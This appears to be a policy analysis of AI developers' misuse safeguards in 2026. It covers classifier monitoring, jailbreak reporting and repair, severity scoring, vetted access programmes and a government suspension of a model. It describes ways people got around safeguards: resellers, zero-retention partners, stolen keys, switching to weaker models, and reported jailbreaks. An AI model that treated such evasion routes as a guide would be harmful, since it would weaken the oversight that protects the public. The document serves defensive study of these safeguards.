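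Anthropic no longer sees the conversation behind an alert, so it cannot check the customer's verdict. It also cannot train its classifiers on the data, which weakens the last step in handling an alert. Anthropic can use a new trick in a bank's traffic to improve the classifiers only if the bank describes it well enough for Anthropic to reproduce it. The same is true of false positives, which Anthropic had hoped to find and reduce with the help of the 30-day rule.

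Monitoring is also harder when an attacker uses keys from several companies, because each company's storage holds only the part of the work done with its own keys. Anthropic can still compare metadata, such as the timing of alerts, but nobody can read the pieces together unless the companies share them.

The arrangement is weakest where the customer is careless or complicit. After Anthropic's bans in May, the scientists on the chikungunya platform continued to reach Claude through partners that had zero data retention. If such a partner joined the new system, it would be responsible for investigating its own users. Anthropic would at least get alerts about patterns across several requests and could then ask questions. Under plain zero retention, it can screen only one request at a time. How well this works depends partly on which companies Anthropic accepts.

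This means the developer learns less from rehearsing on some of its most valuable traffic. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses. It can still practise running the scans and following up alerts, but what it learns about new kinds of attack now depends on what customers choose to tell it.

### What Anthropic's monitoring has found

The September 2026 report covers cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and the unauthorised copying of Claude's abilities by other AI companies. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, so they don't show which kinds of misuse are most common.

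It is often unclear how a case came to light. Anthropic says its own detection systems or investigations found seven of the nine influence operations. The investigative project All Eyes on Wagner tipped it off about a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI told it about a Kenyan one after noticing repeat activity on OpenAI's platform. Anthropic attributes at least four of its six weapons cases to "internal investigations", which could mean that a classifier raised a flag or that an analyst went looking. The difference matters for judging how much a developer can automate.

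The cases also differ in how far the actors had got when Anthropic stepped in.

| Case | Situation when Anthropic acted |
|---|---|
| Social media surveillance platform linked to the vendor S2T | Pilot stage, with no evidence of later stages used on real targets |
| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles published, but little sign of a real audience |
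| Guided rocket project in northern Yemen | One test firing, which appears to have failed |
| Chinese-speaking espionage group | About 50 organisations targeted, student and citizen records stolen |
| French-speaking hacktivist using stolen keys | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Phone surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service | Already installed, and able to run without Claude |

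Anthropic caught the first two cases early because the groups were using Claude to prepare for harm that would come later. The hackers used it during their break-ins, which can be very fast. In one case linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. If an alert waits until the next morning for a reviewer, the attackers will already have that victim's data, and monitoring can protect only later victims. Defense against such attacks therefore depends mostly on the live classifier.

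Biological research is slower, which gives monitoring more time. In May 2026 Anthropic discovered a researcher who had spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. He used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the company's weaker models, because the classifiers on stronger ones blocked this kind of work. Anthropic judged that he got mostly clerical help. Banning a group does not remove what it has already built. The rocket engineers in Yemen had finished a simulation toolkit that runs offline, and the Malian system uses its own local model.

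Apart from one case of copying, Anthropic found none of this misuse on Fable or Mythos models. Their stronger safeguards may be the reason, but Fable 5 had been public for less than three of the nine months the report covers, and the report can't include misuse that nobody detected. David Stiefel of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, writes in *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* that the most encouraging part is that Anthropic detected and disrupted the attempts. His assessment, too, covers only the attempts Anthropic noticed.

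The cases on models less capable than Fable and Mythos are good evidence that running safeguards early is useful practice. Anthropic learned from them how people use resellers, zero retention and other companies' models to get around its controls, and the same methods would help someone trying to get access to a more dangerous model. Two cases involving toxin research also changed its view of what classifiers can do. The research had both medical and harmful uses, and the classifier, which Anthropic had built to stop novices from making known weapons, let most of it through as intended. Anthropic concluded that it could offer its strongest biological abilities safely only through trusted access. A test set could have shown that the classifier allowed such requests, but not that state-supported researchers were sending them from countries where Claude is not available.

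The numbers Anthropic gives mostly describe results. In a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, or about 16 a week. A search through 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. For its cyber, surveillance, weapons and biology cases, the September report does not give the number of alerts staff had to read, the share that proved real or the hours staff spent, so another developer could learn from these cases what to look for but could not estimate how many reviewers it would need.

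## Staff, access rules and procedures for fixing failures

A reviewer who finds misuse, or an outsider who finds a jailbreak, can only report it. Someone else must be on call with the authority and skill to change the safeguard. A developer can write most of the procedures for this before it has a dangerous model, but they may still fail the first time staff use them.

### Who may change a safeguard

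The biggest decision is which level of protection a model needs. Under the policy Anthropic followed in May 2025, its chief executive made that decision with a Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a group of internal safety leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

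Such decisions come up a few times a year. Staff have to make smaller ones much more often, such as tightening a classifier after an attack, exempting a customer or dropping a rule that blocks harmless questions. Anthropic tightens safeguards faster than it relaxes them. In June 2026, it promised to start deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity. It took several weeks to relax Fable 5's biology classifier that summer.

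It makes sense for the process of loosening a classifier to be slower than the process of tightening it, because a classifier that is too loose may give away information that the developer can't take back, while one that is too strict annoys customers only until somebody corrects it. The slower process also gives staff some protection against pressure from customers who complain.

Somebody also has to be on call. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it was creating a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty takes at least four people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays and illness. It takes about ten if each shift needs both a security expert to judge whether an answer would help an attacker and an engineer who can change the classifier. Anthropic doubled its safeguard staff for the launch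 of Fable 5 by borrowing from other teams, but a permanent watch needs people assigned to it permanently.

Anthropic also promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share the new safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them independently. It didn't define "significant" or set a deadline, so the person on call has to decide whether a report that arrives at night can wait until morning. Companies also need to tell customers about changes. When OpenAI moved flagged users to a weaker model in February 2026, at least one of them had to work out from the logs that they had been switched.

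### From report to repair

Under Anthropic's 2025 plan for ASL-3, staff would sort reported jailbreaks by severity and aim to strengthen the classifiers against them within days to weeks, depending on the threat. A case from June 2026 shows the steps in more detail. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

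Reports like this can come from several sources. Anthropic pays outside testers for them and gives government testers access to its classifiers. Testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AISI tried several versions of the classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to Anthropic, they found a range of vulnerabilities both before and after deployment, so testing before launch had missed some. The US government learned of the Amazon report and responded with export controls, which led Anthropic to suspend the model until 1 July.

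The next step is to confirm that the technique works and find out what an attacker gains from it. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had entered Fable 5's safety margin but had not exposed any ability unique to the model.

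If staff decide to repair the classifier, they need more examples than the reporter supplied. Under the 2025 plan, a language model writes the extra examples by varying the observed attack, as in Anthropic's earlier retraining test. Retraining on these variations works less well against other types of attack, so a repair can stop one trick while a related one still works.

Staff then have to test whether the new classifier stops the reported technique, whether it still stops the old ones and how many harmless requests it now blocks. The stricter Fable 5 classifier stopped the Amazon technique but blocked more harmless programming requests. CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after this repair and, by Anthropic's account, found both extremely strong.

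The repaired classifier went into service when the model returned, 19 days after the government's order. That fits the "days to weeks" of the 2025 plan, but it isn't a good measure of Anthropic's normal speed. The model was offline, so no attacker could use the technique on it in the meantime. Anthropic also had unusually strong reasons to hurry because its best public product was off the market, and it had to satisfy the government as well as its own staff.

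### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government responded very differently to the same report. Anthropic considered it a borderline case involving routine defensive work, while the government restricted the model. On 30 June 2026 Anthropic proposed four criteria, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so that developers and officials could at least describe a jailbreak in the same terms:

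- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including weaker AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different attack tasks the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

Capability gain and ease of weaponisation are easy to confuse. Capability gain depends on whether the answers help somebody who is already good at hacking, while ease of weaponisation depends on how good the attacker has to be at prompting AI models. A technique that needs sixty careful messages is hard to weaponise but may still produce an expert-level attack.

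Shortly after Fable 5 came back, Anthropic turned the four criteria into a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Staff add up the scores on the criteria to get a provisional level. They may raise it, for instance if the flaw will take a long time to repair or combines with another open one, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, unless staff choose to raise it.

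The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before anyone knew about it would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would score zero, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

The Amazon technique would also score zero by this standard, since weaker models could do everything it unlocked. Anthropic's comparison with other models supports that result. But the company drafted the scale just after a damaging dispute over this report, and it benefits from a scale that would have given the report the lowest score. An agreed standard needs support from people who don't sell models.

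The proposal has since moved to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023. In November 2026 the Forum released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari's *Explained* says the framework is meant to provide a common way to measure attempts to get past cybersecurity safeguards, so it does not grade jailbreaks for biological weapons. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum kept four components much like Anthropic's and scores each from zero to three. Two components measure severity and two measure likelihood. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

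Two invented cases show how the scores work. In the narrow case, someone posts a prompt on a public forum that makes a model write an exploit for one known flaw in an old office printer. The prompt works on the first try, and weaker models can already do most of the job. In the broad case, a team of specialists spends three months developing a sixty-message procedure and reports it privately. The procedure makes the model write malware and break into networks almost as well as it could without safeguards.

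| Component | Narrow case | Broad case |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 1 (slightly better than weaker models) | 3 (close to the unguarded model) |
| Breadth | 0 (one flaw) | 3 (unrelated kinds of attack) |
| Ease of weaponisation | 3 (one prompt) | 1 (sixty careful messages) |
| Discoverability | 3 (public) | 0 (months of work, kept private) |
| Plain sum | 7 | 7 |

Adding up the scores gives the two cases the same total, though hardly anyone would want the on-call team to treat them alike. The Forum therefore gives capability gain the most weight. According to Tom's Hardware, capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, so the printer case should end up well below the broad one. If one of the specialists in the broad case leaked the procedure, its discoverability score would rise from zero to three and its sum to ten, without any change in the model. Staff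 therefore have to keep rescoring a jailbreak until they fix it.

### From exemptions to trusted access

Fixing a failure usually makes the classifier stricter for everyone, but trusted access lifts some blocks for people whose identity and purpose the developer has checked.

In May 2025, Anthropic granted exemptions from the ASL-3 classifiers case by case. It considered organisations it already had a relationship with, and checked that they were legitimate, had basic security and had followed its usage policy. The exemptions covered only certain classifier actions, and Anthropic continued to monitor the users. Deciding case by case was manageable because the classifiers blocked little outside biological weapons research.

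Cybersecurity has many more legitimate users. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with new cyber safeguards in April 2026, it also opened the Cyber Verification Program, which security professionals could apply to join. The program had a single level of access at first. By the summer, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, approval lifted blocks on dual-use work such as exploiting vulnerabilities, but not on ransomware or mass data theft. The company aimed to decide within two business days. It expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and offered an appeal form.

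Extending the programme to the Mythos models was harder because they are so good at cyberattacks. In June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such abilities. One of its answers was to give customers the results of the model's work without letting them prompt it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code and return a list of flaws with suggested patches, but cannot ask the model for an exploit. This needs far less vetting than direct access, but it helps only with tasks that someone has already built a product for.

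Since 6 October 2026, the programme has had three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out in detail.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it permits | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a flaw is real | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, building attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
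| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access must show a government identity document and may have to take a live photograph. A company's own red team must provide proof of the company's security programme, confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and evidence of skill, such as a professional certificate or a past test report. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify if it has been registered for a year, has two certified testers and can show recent work for a client. Anthropic and the US government together review each application for Specialized Access.

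The applicant's own security also matters, because a thief who steals an approved company's key can use the model with the same safeguards lifted. Anthropic requires approved organisations to replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will no longer accept such keys for Defense Access. In an earlier case, a thief used a stolen key for about three weeks. Under the seven-day rule, the thief would have needed another key after a week at most.

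Some limits apply in every tier. Nobody may use the models for extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage or election interference, and the biology safeguards stay on. Members must let Anthropic retain their data to watch for misuse, unless they already have an exemption for its most capable models. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees policy violations. An administrator at the approved company decides which colleagues get access, so Anthropic also depends on that person's judgement.

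### What applicants complain of

Some customers could not find out where to apply. In the forum thread *Cyber blocks*, a developer of security software complained that Opus 4.8 had become basically unusable in Cursor, a programming tool that offers models from several companies. According to Anthropic's form, the developer had to apply through Cursor, but Cursor had no form. Cursor's staff replied that they were working on it and would start with large business customers. A user in another thread, *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, learned that people on individual plans still had no access. Customers who reached Claude through Amazon Bedrock also had to wait, because Bedrock did not support the human review of flagged conversations that Anthropic requires by default.

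Other applicants were approved quickly. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher who was blocked by the safeguards in the morning and approved by Anthropic within three hours. It suggests that published work under the name of a known organisation made the difference. If so, the early programme favoured people who were already visible over capable newcomers. The October rules at least state what evidence is enough.

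Members can still be blocked after approval. Fintable (2026) posted a letter of 2 September in which Anthropic's safeguards team asks blocked members to check first that they are using the approved account and that the work falls within their approval. If both are in order, they can report a false positive, and staff will look at the specific block. These reports are unusually useful to a developer because they come from verified testers with signed contracts, who are very probably doing legitimate work, whereas a complaint from an anonymous user might come from an attacker.

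By the time Anthropic introduced the tiers, reviews for Red Team Access were taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand. Practice takes staff time as well as computing. In a hypothetical month when 300 firms apply and each review takes four hours, the reviews would take 1,200 hours, or the time of about eight full-time staff. The number of reviewers has to grow with the number of applicants, because a faster classifier doesn't shorten these reviews.

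### Trusted access in biology

Biologists waited longer for their own programme. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology. In early September it was open by invitation only, according to IntuitionLabs, a firm that writes about AI for the drug industry. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, researchers could apply, and that model was available to vetted organisations in both fields.

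OpenAI has a similar arrangement, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, for selected institutions that have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls, among other things, before giving them a less restricted version of its services. It calls its approach conservative and concedes that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for researchers doing beneficial work. The program is not open to biologists without an institution. In cybersecurity, by contrast, both companies verify individuals.

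Caution about giving individuals access is easier to defend in biology than in security testing. A security tester can show that a client has agreed to the test, and the client bears most of the risk. Nobody can consent on behalf of everyone who might catch an engineered virus, so the developer has to rely on the laboratory's controls, which a lone researcher usually lacks.

### Drills and live incidents

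Trusted access gives staff daily practice because applications and complaints keep arriving. But severe jailbreaks are rare, and better classifiers make them rarer. If a developer sees two a year and six people share on-call duty, each person will handle one about every three years, which isn't often enough to become good at it.

A planned drill can fill this gap. A manager could have a trusted tester submit a realistic universal jailbreak at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, without warning the people on duty, and time how long they take to confirm it, score it, reach someone authorized to tighten the classifier, and call the government. With one drill a month, each of the six would get two a year. The developer could run the repair on a copy of the system so that a rushed classifier wouldn't affect customers.

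In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI recommended safety drills at least once a year so that staff would have practised responding to a fast-moving emergency and to commercial pressure during one. The 2025 version does not seem to repeat this recommendation. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic also promised to run exercises for several kinds of incident, including a severe jailbreak of a deployed model that might require the company to restrict access.

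No developer appears to have published the result of such a drill. The closest substitutes are paid attacks on a working system, such as the trial Anthropic ran with HackerOne before the launch of Opus 4. These attacks led to repairs, but Anthropic knew when they would take place, and its published results cover the classifiers more than the staff. A useful report on a drill could be very short, giving the time the jailbreak came in, the time of each decision, and what went wrong in between.

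Live incidents are better than drills at exposing problems that nobody thought to include in the script. In June 2026, Anthropic found that it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, which it needed to do to comply with the export order. A drill among its own engineers would probably have ended once they had repaired the classifier. Rehearsing what actually happened would have required someone, preferably from the government, to play the government's part.

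## Whether the lessons carried over to more capable models

By June 2026 Anthropic had run classifiers against biological weapons for just over a year and against cyberattacks for 54 days. On 9 June it deployed both kinds on Claude Fable 5, a far more capable model than those it had practised on. OpenAI took smaller steps, from precautionary High ratings in 2025 to its first Critical model in September 2026. These cases are the best available test of how much carries over, because in each one the developer went on to release the kind of model it had practised for.

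### From Opus 4.7 to Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. Only partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software, could use it. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that 12 companies had access at first and about 40 more joined later.

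Anthropic promised to try new cyber safeguards on weaker models before it released anything like Mythos to the public, and it started with Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April. Anthropic said that what it learned from real-world use would help it work towards that broad release. The previous Opus model, 4.6, had no safeguards that blocked cyber requests, so the company had little such experience to build on.

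Opus 4.7 was an easy model to guard because it was worse at cyberattacks than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had experimented during training with ways to reduce that ability further. This made the trial safer but less informative, since skilled attackers had little reason to spend weeks on a model that could not help them much. In *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*, Bathgate wanted to see tests of the new safeguards, because refusals do not guarantee that attackers can't reach the underlying ability.

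Fable 5 followed Opus 4.7 by 54 days, which left little time to collect lessons and act on them. Anthropic later needed several weeks to rewrite and retrain one biology classifier. If such a round takes four weeks, 54 days is slightly too short for two. The company also doubled its safeguard staff in the last month before the launch. Opus 4.7 may have shown how much work was left, or Anthropic may have planned for too few people from the start. If the plan was too small, the extra staff may have contributed more than the rehearsal did.

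In its launch post, Anthropic describes Fable 5's classifiers as an extension of its previous work with extra coverage. Much of the extra coverage was for what the company calls agentic hacking, in which a model carries out several stages of a break-in, such as scouting a network and moving from one machine to the next. In tests where no one tried to evade the classifiers, they kept Fable 5 from making any progress on such tasks.

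So the general design carried over, but it is hard to find evidence that anything more specific did. In describing the safeguards, both the launch post and the account Anthropic published three weeks later mention Opus 4.7 only for comparison. Neither identifies a rule the company changed or a fault it fixed because of those 54 days. Anthropic may have learned a great deal that it did not describe, but an outsider can't trace any specific feature of Fable 5 to the rehearsal from these two posts.

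The Cyber Verification Program, which vets security professionals, is easier to trace. Anthropic opened it with Opus 4.7 and still runs it, but it was not ready for the stronger model in June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, had no clear timeline for a more standardised way of giving vetted users access to Mythos 5. The programme got its current three tiers in October, almost four months after the launch.

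### What the tests before launch could show

The evidence that Fable 5's safeguards worked came mostly from tests on Fable 5 itself. One outside partner sent it single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The model complied with none of the requests, and the partner found Fable 5's safeguards more robust than those of any other model it tested, including Opus 4.7.

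This shows improvement since April, but several things had changed at once. Anthropic had more staff, broader classifiers and a much wider safety margin. The wider margin alone would improve such a result, because a classifier that blocks more requests of every kind also blocks more harmful ones.

Anthropic also paid outside testers, who found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. The number sounds large, but suppose such testers find universal jailbreaks at random, on average one every 333 hours. The chance that they find none in 1,000 hours is then

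e^(−1,000/333) ≈ 0.05

or about 5 percent. At the usual standard of 95 percent confidence, the result therefore rules out only rates higher than that. Five people working full time put in 333 hours in less than two weeks.

The UK's AISI got further than the paid testers. Anthropic disclosed in the launch post that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial testing period. Anthropic did not say how much, but the result suggests that testers' skill matters more than the hours they spend. Other outside specialists had failed to find a universal jailbreak on long tasks by then. Anthropic expected that people would eventually find some, and wanted this to take enough time and effort for it to notice an attacker in time.

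There was also no written standard that the cyber safeguards had to meet. In August, rud.is (2026), a security blog, pointed out that Anthropic's scaling policy does not include offensive cyber among its threat models or set a threshold for it. The policy does specify how robust the classifiers for biological weapons must be. Anthropic declared its cyber safeguards robust enough for a general release, but outsiders had no standard in the policy to check that against. OpenAI at least defines High and Critical cyber abilities in advance.

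### The suspension of Fable 5

Fable 5 stayed online for three days. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a call with White House officials about another matter. Herrera and Nolan report that he mentioned that Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards, and that the officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had already told Anthropic about the bypass. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

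Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and did not explain the threat. A Commerce Department order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model in any country. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

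Anthropic could not withdraw the model from just one group of users because it had no reliable way to verify nationality, so it cut off everyone worldwide. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter came.

It would have been odd to practise for the June order on Opus 4.7. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had long held that using software remotely is not an export. Companies relied on three of its published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. The June order treated remote access to a model as an export, and a customer with employees in Canada soon challenged it in court. A rehearsal can reveal that a developer is bad at following existing rules, but it does little to prepare the developer for a rule the government has not yet made.

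Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts in AI security consider impossible at present. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to the letter, quoted in Fortune (2026), the joint work had "yielded significant progress". Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government knew who would be using it.

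The department withdrew all the controls on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the stricter classifier, which also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already found the model too restrictive.

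Practice most plausibly helped with the repair. Anthropic had retrained classifiers against new jailbreaks many times since 2025, and it did so again here while negotiating with the government. But running Opus 4.7 for longer would probably not have exposed the problem. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.7 and several other models could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. The demonstration would have been ordinary programming help from a weaker model, but it became an incident because it came from Fable 5, which had a much wider safety margin and a reputation for superhuman hacking.

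### How well Anthropic's defence holds up

Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do everything the Amazon researchers had shown. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, agreed after reading the report, which Anthropic had given her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report because the researchers had asked the sort of questions that defenders ask. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* describes an open letter in which dozens of security specialists wrote that other commercial and open models could reproduce the findings.

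These specialists have a stake in the outcome, because they use such models at work and wanted Fable 5 back. But anyone with the report can easily test their claim, and the government has not published a result that contradicts it.

The government has published very little. Officials told Anthropic that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber abilities, and one told Axios that they did not regard other models as national security threats because none exceeded the bar set by Mythos. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* noted in June that the government had not made the order or its reasons public. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked who had done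 the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order.

CAISI's findings are hard to check from outside. According to *AISN #75*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, administration officials reportedly told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its model evaluations. Only Anthropic has reported that CAISI found its safeguards very strong, so this evidence in the company's favour is also hard to check. In a public statement on the release, quoted in *AISN #76*, Lutnick said that the government worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, but he did not explain why officials were satisfied.

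The disagreement was partly about how to interpret a bypass. Anthropic and its defenders judged the Amazon technique by what the researchers got the model to produce. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. A bypass that produces only harmless material could still be a sign that a determined attacker will get further. Anthropic answers that its safety margin is meant to absorb such breaches.

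The public evidence favours Anthropic on what the researchers obtained. It is less clear how well the safeguards would have withstood a hostile government. AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak gives some reason for concern, although nothing published shows that American officials relied on it.

The order also had causes that no classifier could have addressed. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

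Running Project Glasswing had given Anthropic two months of practice in choosing trusted users, but it had also made the government trust the company less. After the suspension, Anthropic promised to give officials expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to have its staff work alongside the government's testers. It had already told the government several times about the planned release of Fable 5, and a source close to the company told Axios that nobody had objected. The new arrangement gives officials more to examine, and so more chance to object, before a model is released.

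### A year of narrow biology classifiers

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it had guarded its models against biological weapons since May 2025, seven times as long as it had blocked cyberattacks. Yet the biology classifiers blocked almost all biology, while Anthropic meant the cyber classifiers to allow debugging, patching and similar work. This suggests that longer practice did not lead to more precise safeguards.

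The year of practice had been with a narrow classifier aimed mainly at novices who might try to make a known weapon. With Fable 5, the company worried about well-funded groups that already employ scientists and want help with highly risky research. It also cited its models' improvement at real scientific tasks.

In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use to carry genetic material into cells. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, supplied unpublished candidates, so the models could not have read the answers. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein programs, without special training for the task. Anthropic concedes that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting. The result is a reason for caution about a much harder and more dangerous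 task, but it doesn't show that the models can do that task.

Running a narrow classifier on Opus 4 would not have revealed this, because it concerns the new model. The old classifier could have worked perfectly for a year and still have targeted the wrong requests. The new group of users is also harder to recognise. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a high blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request about that work could look much like one from somebody who wants a poison.

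Some of the practice helped. Anthropic already had software that could run classifiers on all its traffic, a way to produce training examples from written rules, and staff who had handled exemptions for biologists. It used the same method of written rules and retraining for the August update, which came 59 days after the launch. The first major relaxation of the cyber classifiers, with Fable 5.1, took 84 days.

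The shorter time is weak evidence that the extra practice in biology helped. The August update mostly unblocked health and school questions, which are easy to distinguish from weapons research. Dual-use research, which would be a better test of a team's experience, remained blocked. The suspension also complicates the comparison, because it took up 19 days and required an extra cyber classifier.

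Anthropic had acknowledged the gap in its classifiers' coverage four months before the launch. It could have practised for the wider task that spring by running a broad classifier in shadow mode on Opus traffic. If it did, biologists still faced the blanket block in June.

A blanket block also uses very little of what a developer learns from a narrow classifier, because the system only has to recognise the subject. A company with no experience of weapons classifiers could probably have done that almost as well.

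### OpenAI from High to Critical

OpenAI's sequence began in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can use a browser and other tools on a person's behalf. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as High in biology. In February 2026, OpenAI took the same precaution in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex. In September, it placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical in cybersecurity and kept the model's full cyber abilities from ordinary users.

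When OpenAI moved from biology to cybersecurity, it had to apply safeguards to a subject with far more legitimate users. Some methods seem to have carried over, since the company again combined automated monitoring with special access for vetted people. But its early cyber checks wrongly moved programmers to a weaker model, and at first OpenAI didn't tell them. Seven months of running biology safeguards had not prepared the company to explain such mistakes to the programmers affected.

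The step from High to Critical was within one subject and took another seven months. By then OpenAI had handled complaints and run its trusted-access programme, and both experiences are useful for a stronger model.

At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework also requires safeguards during development, when no customers are using the model. OpenAI had little chance to practise these with its High-level models. A company that monitors millions of programmers learns about false positives and stolen accounts, but not much about controlling a model that only its own staff can use.

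Government pressure makes the sequence harder to interpret. On 26 June, the day of the exemption for Mythos 5, a developer announced that, at the government's request, it would release its new models first to a small group of trusted partners. It called this a "short-term step". Mayer Brown does not name the developer, but it was evidently OpenAI, and *AISN #76* covers OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6. So before OpenAI restricted Astra, officials had asked it to restrict a weaker model, and it had seen a competitor lose its best product for 19 days. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models.

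OpenAI may have restricted Astra's cyber functions because of what it learned from GPT-5.3-Codex, because of its framework, or because of what happened to Anthropic. The order of events fits all three explanations. To tell them apart, readers would need OpenAI to publish which problems it found on the earlier model and what it changed on Astra as a result.

### Lessons that lasted and lessons that expired

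Across the three sequences, methods for building and repairing safeguards mostly carried over, but decisions about what to block did not last long.

| Lesson | What happened on the more capable model | How well it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers that read the traffic | Anthropic extended them to more subjects for Fable 5 | Well |
| Cheap first check, costly second check | Still useful, but wider coverage may send more traffic to the second check | The method better than the cost figure |
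| Retraining a classifier | Anthropic did it against the Amazon technique and again for the biology update | Well |
| Vetting security professionals | Anthropic kept its programme but reorganised it in October | Well, after changes |
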